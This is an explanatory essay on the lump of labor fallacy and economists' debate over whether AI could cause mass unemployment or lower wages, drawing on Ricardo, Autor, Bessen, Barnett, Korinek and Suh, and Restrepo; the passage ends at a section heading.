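# The lump of labor fallacy and economists' skepticism about AI-driven mass unemployment

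## Where the lump of labor charge comes from and what it says

The lump of labor fallacy is the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that any work done by a machine or a newcomer is lost to existing workers. Economists have made this charge against people who feared immigration, schemes that retired older workers early to make room for the young, campaigns for shorter hours, and the fear of machines. They now also make it against the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause mass unemployment. They argue that earlier machines took over a great deal of work and people found other work to do. Economists now disagree about whether that reasoning still holds for machines that could do nearly everything.

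In this debate, a job is a bundle of tasks, or units of work, some of which a machine may take over. A machine substitutes for labor when it does a worker's task, and complements labor when it raises the value of the tasks that remain with the worker. Technological unemployment, a phrase John Maynard Keynes used in 1930, is joblessness that arises because machines replace labor faster than people find new uses for it. Even if workers keep their jobs, their real wage, meaning what their pay can buy, may fall. The labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, may also fall, even while jobs and real wages grow, if profits grow faster.

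### The argument in numbers

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of some good a year, and a new machine doubles what each of them can make. The number of jobs equals total output divided by output per worker, and the machine determines only output per worker. If customers still buy 100 units, 50 jobs remain. If they buy 150, 75 remain. At 200 everyone keeps a job, and at 250 the firm has to hire 25 more people. A prediction that 50 jobs will be lost relies on the unstated premise that output stays at 100, which is the "lump" in the fallacy's name.

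The premise may be true of a single firm or trade, so the rebuttal concerns the rest of the economy. Suppose customers want only 100 units, and a machine lets the firm make them with 50 fewer workers. Setting aside the cost of the machine, the firm saves 50 wages a year. If competition pushes the price down, customers keep the money. Otherwise it goes to the owners as profit or to the remaining workers as higher pay. Whoever gets it can spend or invest it, and somebody has to make what they buy. If they spent all of it on services whose only cost was labor at the old wage, they would create 50 jobs. If only half of each dollar paid wages, the first round of spending would support 25 jobs, and any further jobs would depend on what the recipients of the other half did with it.

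So the rebuttal works only if people spend the savings on things that still take human labor to make, and only if the dismissed workers can do that labor. It also addresses only the number of jobs, not their pay. It would still be correct if all 50 workers found new jobs at half their old pay.

### Ricardo and the cotton trade

Economists gave this answer long before the error had a name. David Ricardo, one of the founders of the discipline, told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the need for workers, as Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) recount in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Two years later he retracted this claim in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

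Ricardo begins the chapter with his old view. If the same labor can make four times as many stockings but people want only twice as many, the stocking trade will dismiss workers. The capital that employed them still exists, though, and its owner will use it to make something else. People will buy it, because the human appetite for comforts and ornaments has no certain limit. Ricardo still thought this was right for landlords and capitalists, but he now thought it was wrong for workers, and he gave an example.

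A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays the year's wages. The workers produce food and necessaries worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of that as profit and has £13,000 left for next year's wages. One year he has half the men build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of food and necessaries. His capital and profit are unchanged. But after he takes his £2,000, only £5,500 remains for wages, so more than half of the labor he used to employ is redundant. From then on, he needs an annual product of only £7,500 to earn the same profit.

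This example does not assume a fixed amount of work. Output can change, and it falls by half. Ricardo argued that owners decide based on profit, which can hold steady while the total product, from which wages are paid, shrinks.

Ricardo qualified the result by noting that he had imagined a machine that arrives suddenly, whereas real inventions come gradually and mostly absorb new savings. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and those savings would soon restore the demand for labor and then increase it. He also warned against discouraging machinery, because the capital would move abroad and employ nobody at home. But in a private letter of June 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he wrote that if machines could do everything that workers did, "there would be no demand for labor." In 1817 he had dismissed that possibility, telling the writer John Barton that no new machine "entirely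 supersedes the use of the labor of man".

Acemoglu and Johnson think that events in the cotton industry probably changed his mind, though nobody has identified the moment. Early in the 18th century, it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton; by about 1795, powered machines had cut this to 300 hours. The spinning machines complemented the labor of handloom weavers, who were needed to turn the cheap yarn into cloth. From about 1780 to 1800, the weaving trade boomed and took in many former spinners. The power loom then mechanized weaving itself, and handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

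It is harder to say how British workers in general fared. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reported that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose only 12 percent. He found that labor's share of income fell from about 60 percent in the late 18th century to about half by the middle of the 19th. Between 1840 and 1900 the real wage rose 123 percent and output per worker rose 90 percent. Allen argues that new techniques raised the demand for capital, which raised the share of income going to profits, and that wages caught up once investment out of those profits had met the demand.

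Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the exercise with better output data and found a smaller gap. By 1820 output per worker was 15.9 percent above its 1770 level, and real wages were 11.6 percent above theirs. He also distinguished what a wage buys from what it costs the employer relative to the price of the employer's goods. British manufactures such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper faster than the things workers bought, so wages could buy little more even while they remained as large a share of the value of output. On his figures the labor share hardly changed, and profits grew at the expense of land rents. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the slow wage growth to rapid population growth, and contrast this with the common explanation that most of the gains from new techniques went to capital.

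The most widely used figures thus show that pay barely rose for decades. Two other wage series, which Crafts mentions but does not prefer, show gains of 35 and 46.5 percent from 1780 to 1840. Historians disagree about how far machines were responsible, but their debate is about wages and shares, and no one in the debate argues that Britain ran out of jobs.

### Schloss and piece-work

The label dates from an 1891 article by David Schloss on why workers disliked piece-work, meaning pay by the item produced. Schloss, who reported on pay systems for the Labour Department of the British Board of Trade, reused part of the article in *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*. One of his examples is a dockyard worker who made washers on a boring machine and had roughly doubled his output since going on piece-work. The man told a visitor that he knew this was wrong: "I am taking away the work of another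 man."

Schloss called the belief behind the remark "the theory of the Lump of Labour". According to this theory, "there is a certain fixed amount of work to be done", and each worker should avoid doing too much so that the work can be shared among everyone. He found the same idea in the rules of a Bradford laborers' union, which in the 1860s warned members not to do double the required work to please the master, because this left other members unemployed all year.

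In a brief refutation, he wrote that the amount of work depends on the conditions under which people do it, including how efficient they are. He otherwise relied on a comparison with machinery, arguing that anyone who wants workers to hold back should also want farmers to replace steam ploughs with iron ones, then iron ploughs with wooden ones, and finally to scratch the ground with their fingers. Machines were therefore part of the discussion from the start, but as an analogy.

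Schloss attributed only some limits on output to this theory. Employers often cut the piece rate once workers sped up, and fast work wore people out. Unions also paid benefits to unemployed members and feared that desperate men would undercut the wage. He said the length of the working day had nothing to do with the matter, and he thought a reduction to eight hours highly desirable.

Later writers nevertheless applied the label to arguments for shorter hours. Tom Walker, a trade union representative who has spent years studying the phrase's history, reconstructs the change in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*. According to Walker, John Rae's *Eight Hours for Work* (1894) supported the eight-hour day but attacked the hope that it would cure unemployment. Rae expected rested workers to produce as much in eight hours as they had in a longer day, which would leave no vacancies to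 fill. He did not use Schloss's phrase, but textbooks later joined it to the attack on shorter hours. One was Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, a staple of first-year courses from the 1950s to the 1970s. By then economists had a newer target in the automation scare of the 1950s, which became a stock example of the fallacy.

### The automation commission of 1966

Unemployment in the United States had crept up from about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War in 1953, and many people blamed automation. In 1964 Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to investigate. Only two of its fourteen members, Howard Bowen and Robert Solow, were economists, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books observed; the others included union leaders, company heads and the sociologist Daniel Bell. The commission published its conclusions in *Technology and the American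 Economy* (1966).

The members restated the 100-worker example in growth rates. Unemployment falls only if output grows faster than the combined growth of productivity and the labor force, less any decline in hours worked. Output had grown by 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960. They estimated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. They blamed weak demand and summed up their view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Their best evidence was that unemployment fell from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent after the government cut taxes in 1964, with no slowdown in technology.

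That is good evidence about an economy in which output per hour was rising by about 3 percent a year. The commission claimed little more, since it looked only ten years ahead and made its forecast conditional on adequate public policy. It attributed the general level of unemployment to demand, but held technology partly responsible for who lost their jobs and where. Although it found no technological unemployment on a national scale, it recommended extensive government action. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, with useful public jobs for people nobody else would hire. It also called for a floor under family income, fourteen years of free public education, a computerized system for matching people to jobs, and permanent help for families who had to move away from declining areas. Five members, including the auto workers' leader Walter Reuther, complained that the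 text still lacked urgency.

### Did anyone hold the theory?

Walker objects that economists attributed to workers a theory that workers did not hold. According to the blog Ecological Headstand (2012), Tom Mann, a leader of the eight-hour campaign, wanted to share out work among the unemployed but expressly denied that the amount of work was fixed. Walker also looked up the fallacy in three economics dictionaries from the 1990s. All three tied it to proposals for shorter hours, but each explained the error differently and none cited anyone who had made it.

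Walker thinks the label drew attention away from a better theory. In 1909 the economist Sydney Chapman argued that tired workers produce less per hour, and that competition pushes the working day past the length at which output is greatest, because an employer who shortens it may lose the rested workers to rivals. Using later estimates of this effect, Walker calculates that cutting a 42-hour week by a tenth would lower output per worker by 5.6 percent, so full-time employment would have to rise by 5.9 percent to keep total output the same. Critics of work-sharing dispute the assumption that output stays constant, although Walker adds that lower unit costs could raise demand.

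He is largely persuasive on the history. Schloss's own examples show workers worried about the jobs of others in their trade. A dockyard needs only so many washers in a given month, and a man can believe that without having a theory about the whole economy.

Inferring 50 lost jobs from doubled productivity alone is a logical mistake, whether or not anyone has ever made it. Walker's evidence does undermine the use of the label as an answer to a particular opponent. The charge is fair if a person who predicts job losses is assuming fixed output, but it does not apply to Ricardo, who based his prediction on an example in which output fell. Nor does a bad argument for job losses show that jobs are safe. In the late 1950s, output did grow too slowly, and unemployment rose.

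In 1917 Robert Hoxie, an American who studied trade unions, described a further limit to the economists' answer, in a passage reproduced in Angry Bear's *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017). He accepted their answer for society as a whole and in the long run, but objected that workers belong to particular groups, and the new jobs may go to a different group.

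## Autor's 2015 case that automation does not end jobs

In 1900, 41 percent of American workers were in farming. By 2000 only 2 percent were, mostly because machines had taken over the work. Yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century, and unemployment rose and fell with the business cycle but showed no lasting increase. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, the labor economist David Autor (2015) asked why automation had not eliminated most jobs long ago, given that firms buy most machines to save labor, the machines do save it, and inventors keep producing more of them.

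Autor quoted the 1966 automation commission's conclusion that total demand determines how many people have work. He also described what happens inside a job when a machine takes over part of it.

### The tasks that remain

Autor's main claim is that automating some of the tasks in a job usually raises the value of the others. Most work needs several inputs at once, such as physical effort and judgment, and improving one does not remove the need for the others. He illustrated this with the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

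Suppose a product takes five steps, each of which succeeds 90 percent of the time. The product sells for $100 if all five succeed and is worthless otherwise. The first four all succeed about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), so a worker who never failed at the fifth would bring in an average of $66 per attempt. If machines take over the first four steps and raise the reliability of each to 99 percent, all four succeed about 96 percent of the time, and the same worker brings in $96. Skill at the fifth step also becomes more valuable, because raising its reliability from 90 to 99 percent now adds $8.65 per attempt, up from $5.90 before the machines.

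This is the step's value to the firm, and the worker's wage need not rise with it. The calculation also assumes that a person still does the fifth step.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, extend the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. They find that labor income can rise when only some tasks are automated. They conclude that the usual indices of automation exposure, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers machines will displace.

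Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give a reason for more caution. They model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps as a "chain". Workers may then lose a step that they would do better than AI, because leaving it in the chain is cheaper overall. Consistent with this, AI in their data is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighboring ones.

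### Bank tellers

Autor's best-known example is the bank teller. The number of automated teller machines (ATMs) in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. ATMs hand out cash and take deposits, which had been much of a teller's work. Yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although their share of all jobs fell.

Autor took the explanation from Bessen (2015), who gave two causes in *Toil and Technology*. First, ATMs made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, and banks competing for customers opened 43 percent more urban branches. Second, the tellers' remaining work became more valuable to the banks. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them loans and other services.

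The branch figures imply that the number of tellers fell by about 7 percent, since banks cut staff per branch by 35 percent while increasing the number of urban branches by 43 percent. They would have needed 54 percent more branches to keep the number of tellers constant. Autor also noted that deregulation had encouraged banks to open branches, so ATMs were responsible for only part of the increase.

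The example no longer holds, because the number of tellers has fallen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 560,000 tellers in 2010 and projected 567,300 for 2020 in the 2012 edition of *Tellers*, its profile of the occupation. In the August 2026 edition, the bureau reports 339,200 tellers in 2025, 39 percent fewer than in 2010, and projects 294,500 for 2035. The decline began before the end of the period Autor described. In a separate survey of employers, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, the bureau found 607,960 tellers in May 2007, 544,150 in May 2011 and 423,570 in May 2020.

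Branch closures explain much of the reversal. ATMs had made branches cheaper to run, but mobile banking let customers do without them. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, show that the number of US branches peaked at over 90,000 around 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023. Banks were most likely to close branches where customers moved their money quickly in search of better interest rates. These customers also tend to adopt mobile banking early and visit branches less.

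Tellers' pay rose relative to other occupations even as their numbers fell, which suggests that the number of jobs in an occupation is a poor guide to its wages. The median teller earned $24,100 a year in 2010, or 71 percent of the median for all occupations, and $43,030 in 2025, or 84 percent. This may be because the remaining tellers do more demanding work, as Bessen's second cause would suggest, but a general rise in pay for entry-level jobs would have had the same effect.

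### Three conditions

Autor himself warned against treating the tellers as typical, and named three conditions that decide how workers fare.

One factor is which tasks a worker can supply. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will probably see his wages fall as excavators spread. The same goes for a teller who can count money but cannot sell loans.

Wages also depend on how easily other people can enter the occupation. If many people can do the tasks that the machine has made more valuable, newcomers will hold wages down. Autor's extreme example is real estate brokers. When house prices and commissions rose, so many people became brokers that the average broker earned no more than before.

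The remaining condition is how demand responds. Let a be productivity, meaning output per worker, and let e be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If wages are fixed and competition keeps the price equal to the labor cost of a unit, doubling a halves the price. The quantity sold is proportional to a^e, and the number of workers needed is that quantity divided by a, so employment in the sector is proportional to a^(e−1).

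Suppose a sector has 100 workers who make 100 units, and productivity doubles:

- If e = 0.5, sales rise to about 141 units and 71 workers remain.
- If e = 1, sales rise to 200 units and all 100 keep their jobs.
- If e = 2, sales rise to 400 units and the sector needs 200 workers.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derived this relationship and used it to explain why employment in many manufacturing industries first rose and then fell. Productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the 19th century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed far more workers. By his rough estimates, the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

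Bessen argues that this happens because people put a product to its most valuable uses first. When cloth was expensive, a buyer might own one set of clothes, so a lower price led to many new purchases. Once people had plenty of clothes and curtains, further price cuts increased sales only slightly. The American industry that wove broad cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes some of the job losses in textiles and steel to trade, especially since the mid-1990s, but most of the decline to technology and changing demand.

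The formula therefore does not show that jobs in an industry threatened by AI are safe. Jobs grow if AI lowers the price of something people want much more of, and shrink if people already have nearly all they want. Bessen expected demand for many services to remain elastic for some time, but he limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, partly because those markets could also become saturated. The formula also covers only machines that make workers more productive. If a machine replaces the workers entirely, higher sales create no jobs for them. That had been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

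### From one sector to the whole economy

Farming shows why a shrinking sector need not reduce total employment. As food became cheaper, households spent a smaller share of their income on it and had more left for other things. Cars destroyed the trades that served horses but created demand for motels and fast food. People with higher incomes also buy more services unrelated to cars, such as restaurant meals, haircuts and cleaning, which machines had changed very little.

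Autor noted that this argument holds only if, as factory goods become cheaper relative to haircuts, people do not switch to them so heavily that the share of spending on haircuts falls. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods must be no greater than one.

A further objection is that people might eventually have enough of everything. Autor answered it by calculating how long an average American worker in 2015 would need to work to earn the average income of 1915. That income was $633 a year, or about $14,700 in 2015 prices. At the 2015 average of $858 a week, earning it would take about 17 weeks. Most people would not accept so low an income in exchange for the extra free time. They do work fewer hours and retire earlier than their great-grandparents did, but they spend much of their free time shopping, traveling and eating out.

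This is good evidence that a century of rising productivity did not exhaust people's wants, but it does not show that meeting future wants will require many workers. People could keep wanting more and buy it from firms that employ hardly anyone.

### New work

Much of the work that absorbed displaced workers was in new occupations. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe two opposing effects. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, which they call displacement. New tasks that people perform have a "reinstatement" effect, which raises the demand for labor and the labor share.

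In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, displacement and reinstatement need not balance. American employment grew more slowly in the three decades before they wrote than in earlier decades, which they attribute to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured new work directly by compiling the job titles that the US census added over eight decades and linking them to census records and patents. In the paper's 2022 version, they found that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Innovations that helped workers do more, rather than replacing them, led to more new titles.

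In a 2021 draft, Autor and colleagues reported that new work appeared mainly in middle-paid factory and office occupations until about 1980, and since then mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. The 60 percent figure counts job titles in use, some of which may be new names for old tasks. It does show that someone in 1940 would have predicted future employment badly by listing the existing occupations and asking which ones machines could take over, but it cannot show that people, rather than machines, will do the next generation of new tasks.

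### Polanyi's paradox

All these arguments assume that people keep some tasks that others will pay for. Which tasks those might be depends on technology, and Autor addressed that question in 2015 by looking at how computers worked.

Programmers traditionally had to understand every step of a task and write it as instructions. Computers therefore took over what Autor calls routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly, which were common in middle-paid jobs. Sales, office, production and machine-operating occupations fell from 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012, while jobs grew at both ends of the pay scale. Professionals and managers benefited because computers made information easier to get, demand for their services kept growing, and long training kept newcomers out. Cleaners, care aides and food workers gained little from computers, and displaced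 workers could easily move into these jobs. After 2000, employment in these jobs grew faster while wages fell.

Autor thought that computers would have trouble going much further because of what he named Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We know more than we can tell". People can break an egg over the edge of a bowl, recognize a bird at a glance, write a persuasive paragraph or think up a hypothesis, but nobody can state the rules they follow, so programmers can't write those rules into software.

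He saw two ways around this. One was for engineers to simplify the surroundings so that an inflexible machine could cope. Robots from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, carried whole warehouse shelves across a level floor to workers, who picked out the items and packed them. Autor wrote that no cost-effective robot could yet do the picking because it took too much dexterity and flexibility.

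The other way was machine learning, in which a computer infers the rules from examples. A programmer who tries to define a chair by its legs, seat and back will miss some chairs and include some tables. A learning system instead uses many labeled pictures to estimate which features make an object likely to be a chair. Autor found the results uneven. IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but in the same match it answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. He called these systems prototypes and acknowledged that some researchers expected them to match or exceed human abilities, but he thought machines would not soon automate the vast majority of tasks. He expected many middle-skill jobs, such as medical technician and electrician, to survive because they mix technical routines with judgment and personal contact.

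By late 2026, machine learning has gone much further than this forecast implied. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, write persuasive paragraphs, propose hypotheses and carry out long software and office tasks. Other systems identify birds from photographs. No programmer wrote the rules for any of these tasks. Physical work has changed more slowly. Robots now also learn to grasp objects from examples, and some pick items in commercial warehouses, but of Autor's four examples, machines lag furthest at breaking an egg.

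Polanyi's paradox is thus no longer a good reason to expect people to keep a task. This matters most for professionals, because Autor expected computers to keep supplying them with information and leave the interpretation to them, and language models now do some of the interpreting. His economic argument still holds even though the forecast failed, but only as long as people still do some of the valuable tasks.

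### Autor's concessions

Autor did not claim that such tasks must always exist, and he wrote that no economic law guarantees every adult a living from "sound mind and good character" alone. He also discussed models by Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff and others in which a burst of robot productivity enriches the older people who own the machines. These owners consume the gains, and later generations face weaker demand for their labor. The harm in those models depends on policy, because a suitable tax on capital can leave people broadly better off.

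Autor argued that if machines ever made human labor superfluous, the main economic problem would be distribution. Most people receive an income because their labor is scarce. Without that scarcity, a society could be enormously rich and still have to decide who owned the wealth and how to share it. He did not expect abundance to make that decision easy, since people have always fought over distribution. But in 2015 he thought this problem was still remote. He agreed with the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who wrote during the automation scare of the 1960s that the world's economic problems for the next generation would be problems of scarcity.

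## Whether the case holds if machines can do every task

Even if the amount of work has no limit, people may not be the ones paid to do it. The lump of labor charge rebuts the claim that work will run out, but not the claim that machines will do the new work as well as the old. In that case, the money that customers save would pay for more machines. Economists now model this possibility as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all economically valuable work.

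### Horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Railroads and the telegraph took over much of what horses did, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee recount in an article excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell, and by 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules remained, according to the economist Brian Albrecht in *You are not a horse*. Americans wanted more hauling and plowing than before, but engines did the work.

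Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, gave one reason workers might not be replaced as horses were in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Horses were only a means of moving things, so nobody minded when engines replaced them, but customers sometimes care whether a person serves them. Imas added that this argument fails if customers don't care enough, or if they care in too few jobs.

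Albrecht points out that demand for human labor would reach zero only if none of the money anyone spends paid a person at any stage of the supply chain. That is a demanding condition, but demand could fall far without reaching zero, as the horse population did. Unlike horses, people own property and vote, which may protect their incomes but does not make employers want their labor.

### Comparative advantage

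The best-known argument that people could keep well-paid jobs even if machines did everything better is based on comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by doing the work for which it gives up the least. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applies this principle to compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems.

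Suppose a certain amount of compute could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor could provide an appointment worth $200. Using the compute for the appointment would gain $1,000 but give up $2,000 of engineering. Having the AI do the engineering and the doctor see the patient is better, because together they produce $2,200.

This explains why the doctor has a job, but it only sets an upper limit on her pay, since nobody will give her more than $200 for an appointment worth $200. Smith expects the price to rise. If AI raised average income to $10 million, few people would hesitate to spend $2,000 on an appointment. He also doesn't think cheaper compute weakens the argument, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it, and diverting any of it to medicine would mean giving up more.

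The argument needs a limit on AI that does not also limit people. Compute is such a limit, but energy and land are not, since people need them too. Smith thinks horses disappeared because the city land and human care they needed became more valuable in other uses, and he accepts that AI could similarly price people out of energy. He thinks this is avoidable, partly because chip factories have become steadily more expensive while energy prices have barely changed, which suggests that something other than energy limits compute. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said good jobs were possible, not certain, and he favored laws to stop data centers from taking too much energy and land.

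Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it protects wages. Both sides gain from trade, but one side's gain may be too small to buy food. Anyone can find a job by accepting low enough pay, so Barnett thinks the dispute should be about whether people can find jobs that pay well.

He starts from a standard formula for output, Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where A is technology, L is labor, K is capital and W is land, and the exponents add up to one. The wage equals the output that one more worker adds. AI that can replace anyone counts as additional labor. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) does the same by replacing L with L + M, where M is machines. If AI systems multiply faster than factories and railroads, each worker has less capital to work with, and wages fall.

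Investment can eventually add capital but not land. If land's exponent is 0.1, multiplying both labor and capital by a thousand halves the wage unless technology doubles. Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to prevent this for many years. He doubts it can do so forever, because productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years.

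In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because workers would die and labor would become scarce again. AI removes this floor, and wages could fall to the cost of the energy that an equally productive AI uses. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. If land stays scarce and innovation slows, his formula supports a fall in wages, but the odds and dates cannot be derived from it.

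### Wages before full automation

Barnett begins with AI that can replace any worker. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the approach to that point. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs. Walking over uneven ground, for example, takes far more compute than adding up a spreadsheet. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. New occupations combine the same small tasks in new ways, so they do not help workers once machines can do all of those tasks.

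The tasks complement one another, so having plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Suppose there are 11 equally important tasks, 10 units of capital and 1 unit of labor, and that a unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labor on any task machines can do. If machines can do five tasks, each of these gets 2 units of capital, and each of the other six gets a sixth of a unit of labor. Labor is scarce and earns far more than capital. If machines can do ten tasks, each gets 1 unit of capital, and the last task gets the whole unit of labor. Labor is then no scarcer than capital and earns no more, even though one task still requires a person.

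Korinek and Suh simulate an economy with this ratio of capital to labor and tasks that are strong complements. Wages rise, with no sign of the coming fall, until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks. By the time machines can do 91 percent, wages have fallen by about 85 percent, to their level before any automation.

More capital postpones the fall. With 100 units of capital instead of 10, machines would have to be able to do 100 of every 101 tasks before labor lost its scarcity. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and saving, and on how many very hard tasks there are:

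- If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, wages can rise forever.
- If there is no limit but very complex tasks are too few, wages eventually collapse.
- If the human brain sets a limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save.

In another scenario, AI automates many tasks in a short burst but leaves a long tail of hard ones, and wages collapse, then recover as capital accumulates. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge.

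### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where an economy with AGI would end up. For each kind of work, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labor used, Q is the compute used, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labor. If AI cannot do the work at all, α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, including physical and social work, and that total compute grows without limit.

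He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do ever more of it, or if its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays bounded. He suggests hospitality, crafts, and possibly academic economics as examples.

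If machines can do every task, people can still do bottleneck work, but AI will do it too, even where people have a comparative advantage. If only people produced food, for example, food production would stand still because the number of people is fixed, while AI multiplied everything else. The price of food would rise until it was profitable to use compute for farming. The same would happen to every other bottleneck. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle. In his example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specializes, but if one is much larger, it may make both goods and set their relative price. As AI grows, it comes to resemble the larger country.

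Once AI does a kind of work, a person who does it saves the compute that AI would have needed, and the value of that compute sets the wage. Suppose ten workers each do the work of 10 units of compute, and each unit adds $2 to output. Each worker then earns $20, and together they do the work of 100 units.

| Units of compute | Total output | Wage per worker | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $400 | $20 | 50% |
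| 1,000 | $2,200 | $20 | 9% |
| 10,000 | $20,200 | $20 | 1% |

In this example, labor's share of income falls almost to zero even though nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. If engineers then make it possible to replace this skill alone with 1 unit of compute, its wage falls to $2. But if every kind of work needed only a tenth as much compute, each unit would produce ten times as much and be worth $20, so the wage would stay at $20. So workers are hurt when their own skill becomes easier to replace than other people's.

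Supplementary work may remain entirely human, but its pay is also capped at the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers. Firms would automate the work if pay rose any higher.

Smith expects the value of compute to keep rising as society gets richer. In Restrepo's basic model, it settles at a constant because each additional unit of compute adds the same amount to output. He also considers a version in which AI does scientific research and better technology multiplies the output of both compute and labor. His formula then implies that wages keep rising even as labor's share of income goes to zero. Workers would get the rising pay Smith hopes for, though technological progress would be the cause.

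The economy may be a long way from this endpoint. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023. That equals the computing power of 1,000 to 100,000 brains, although AI may need less computation than a brain to do the same work. Wages adjust gradually if a shortage of compute limits automation, but if compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay.

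### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages will be no lower than they were before AGI. Suppose the average wage was $15 before and is $12 afterwards. A representative group of workers could move to a "no-AGI zone" and produce as they used to, earning $15 each. The rest of the economy would lose only $12 for each worker who left, so total output would rise. But competitive markets already make output as large as possible, so no such move can increase it, and the average wage cannot be $12. The proof concerns only total wages, so some workers may still earn less than before.

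The proof assumes that the zone needs nothing scarce except its members' labor. Suppose each worker used to produce $18 and pay $3 of it in rent for land. If data centers push the rent up to $8, the zone can pay only $10, so the average wage outside it could be $12. Scarce energy would have the same effect. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together still could not fall. Even then, people who have only their labor to sell could lose income, because the higher rents would go to landowners.

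In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that the proof compares AGI with an economy that has no automation at all. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose from further automation. They also fear that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop workers from receiving the full value of what they produce. And they doubt that compute can replace all work, whatever the price, since people watch athletes because the athletes are human.

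They also expect slow progress, because some abilities need enormous amounts of compute. As evidence, they cited a best AI score of 16 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which tests the ability to apply unfamiliar rules, compared with 62 percent for the average person. Later AI systems have scored far higher. But the point about cost does not depend on the score, because a firm has no reason to replace a worker with an AI system that can do the job but costs more.

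### Services valued for being human

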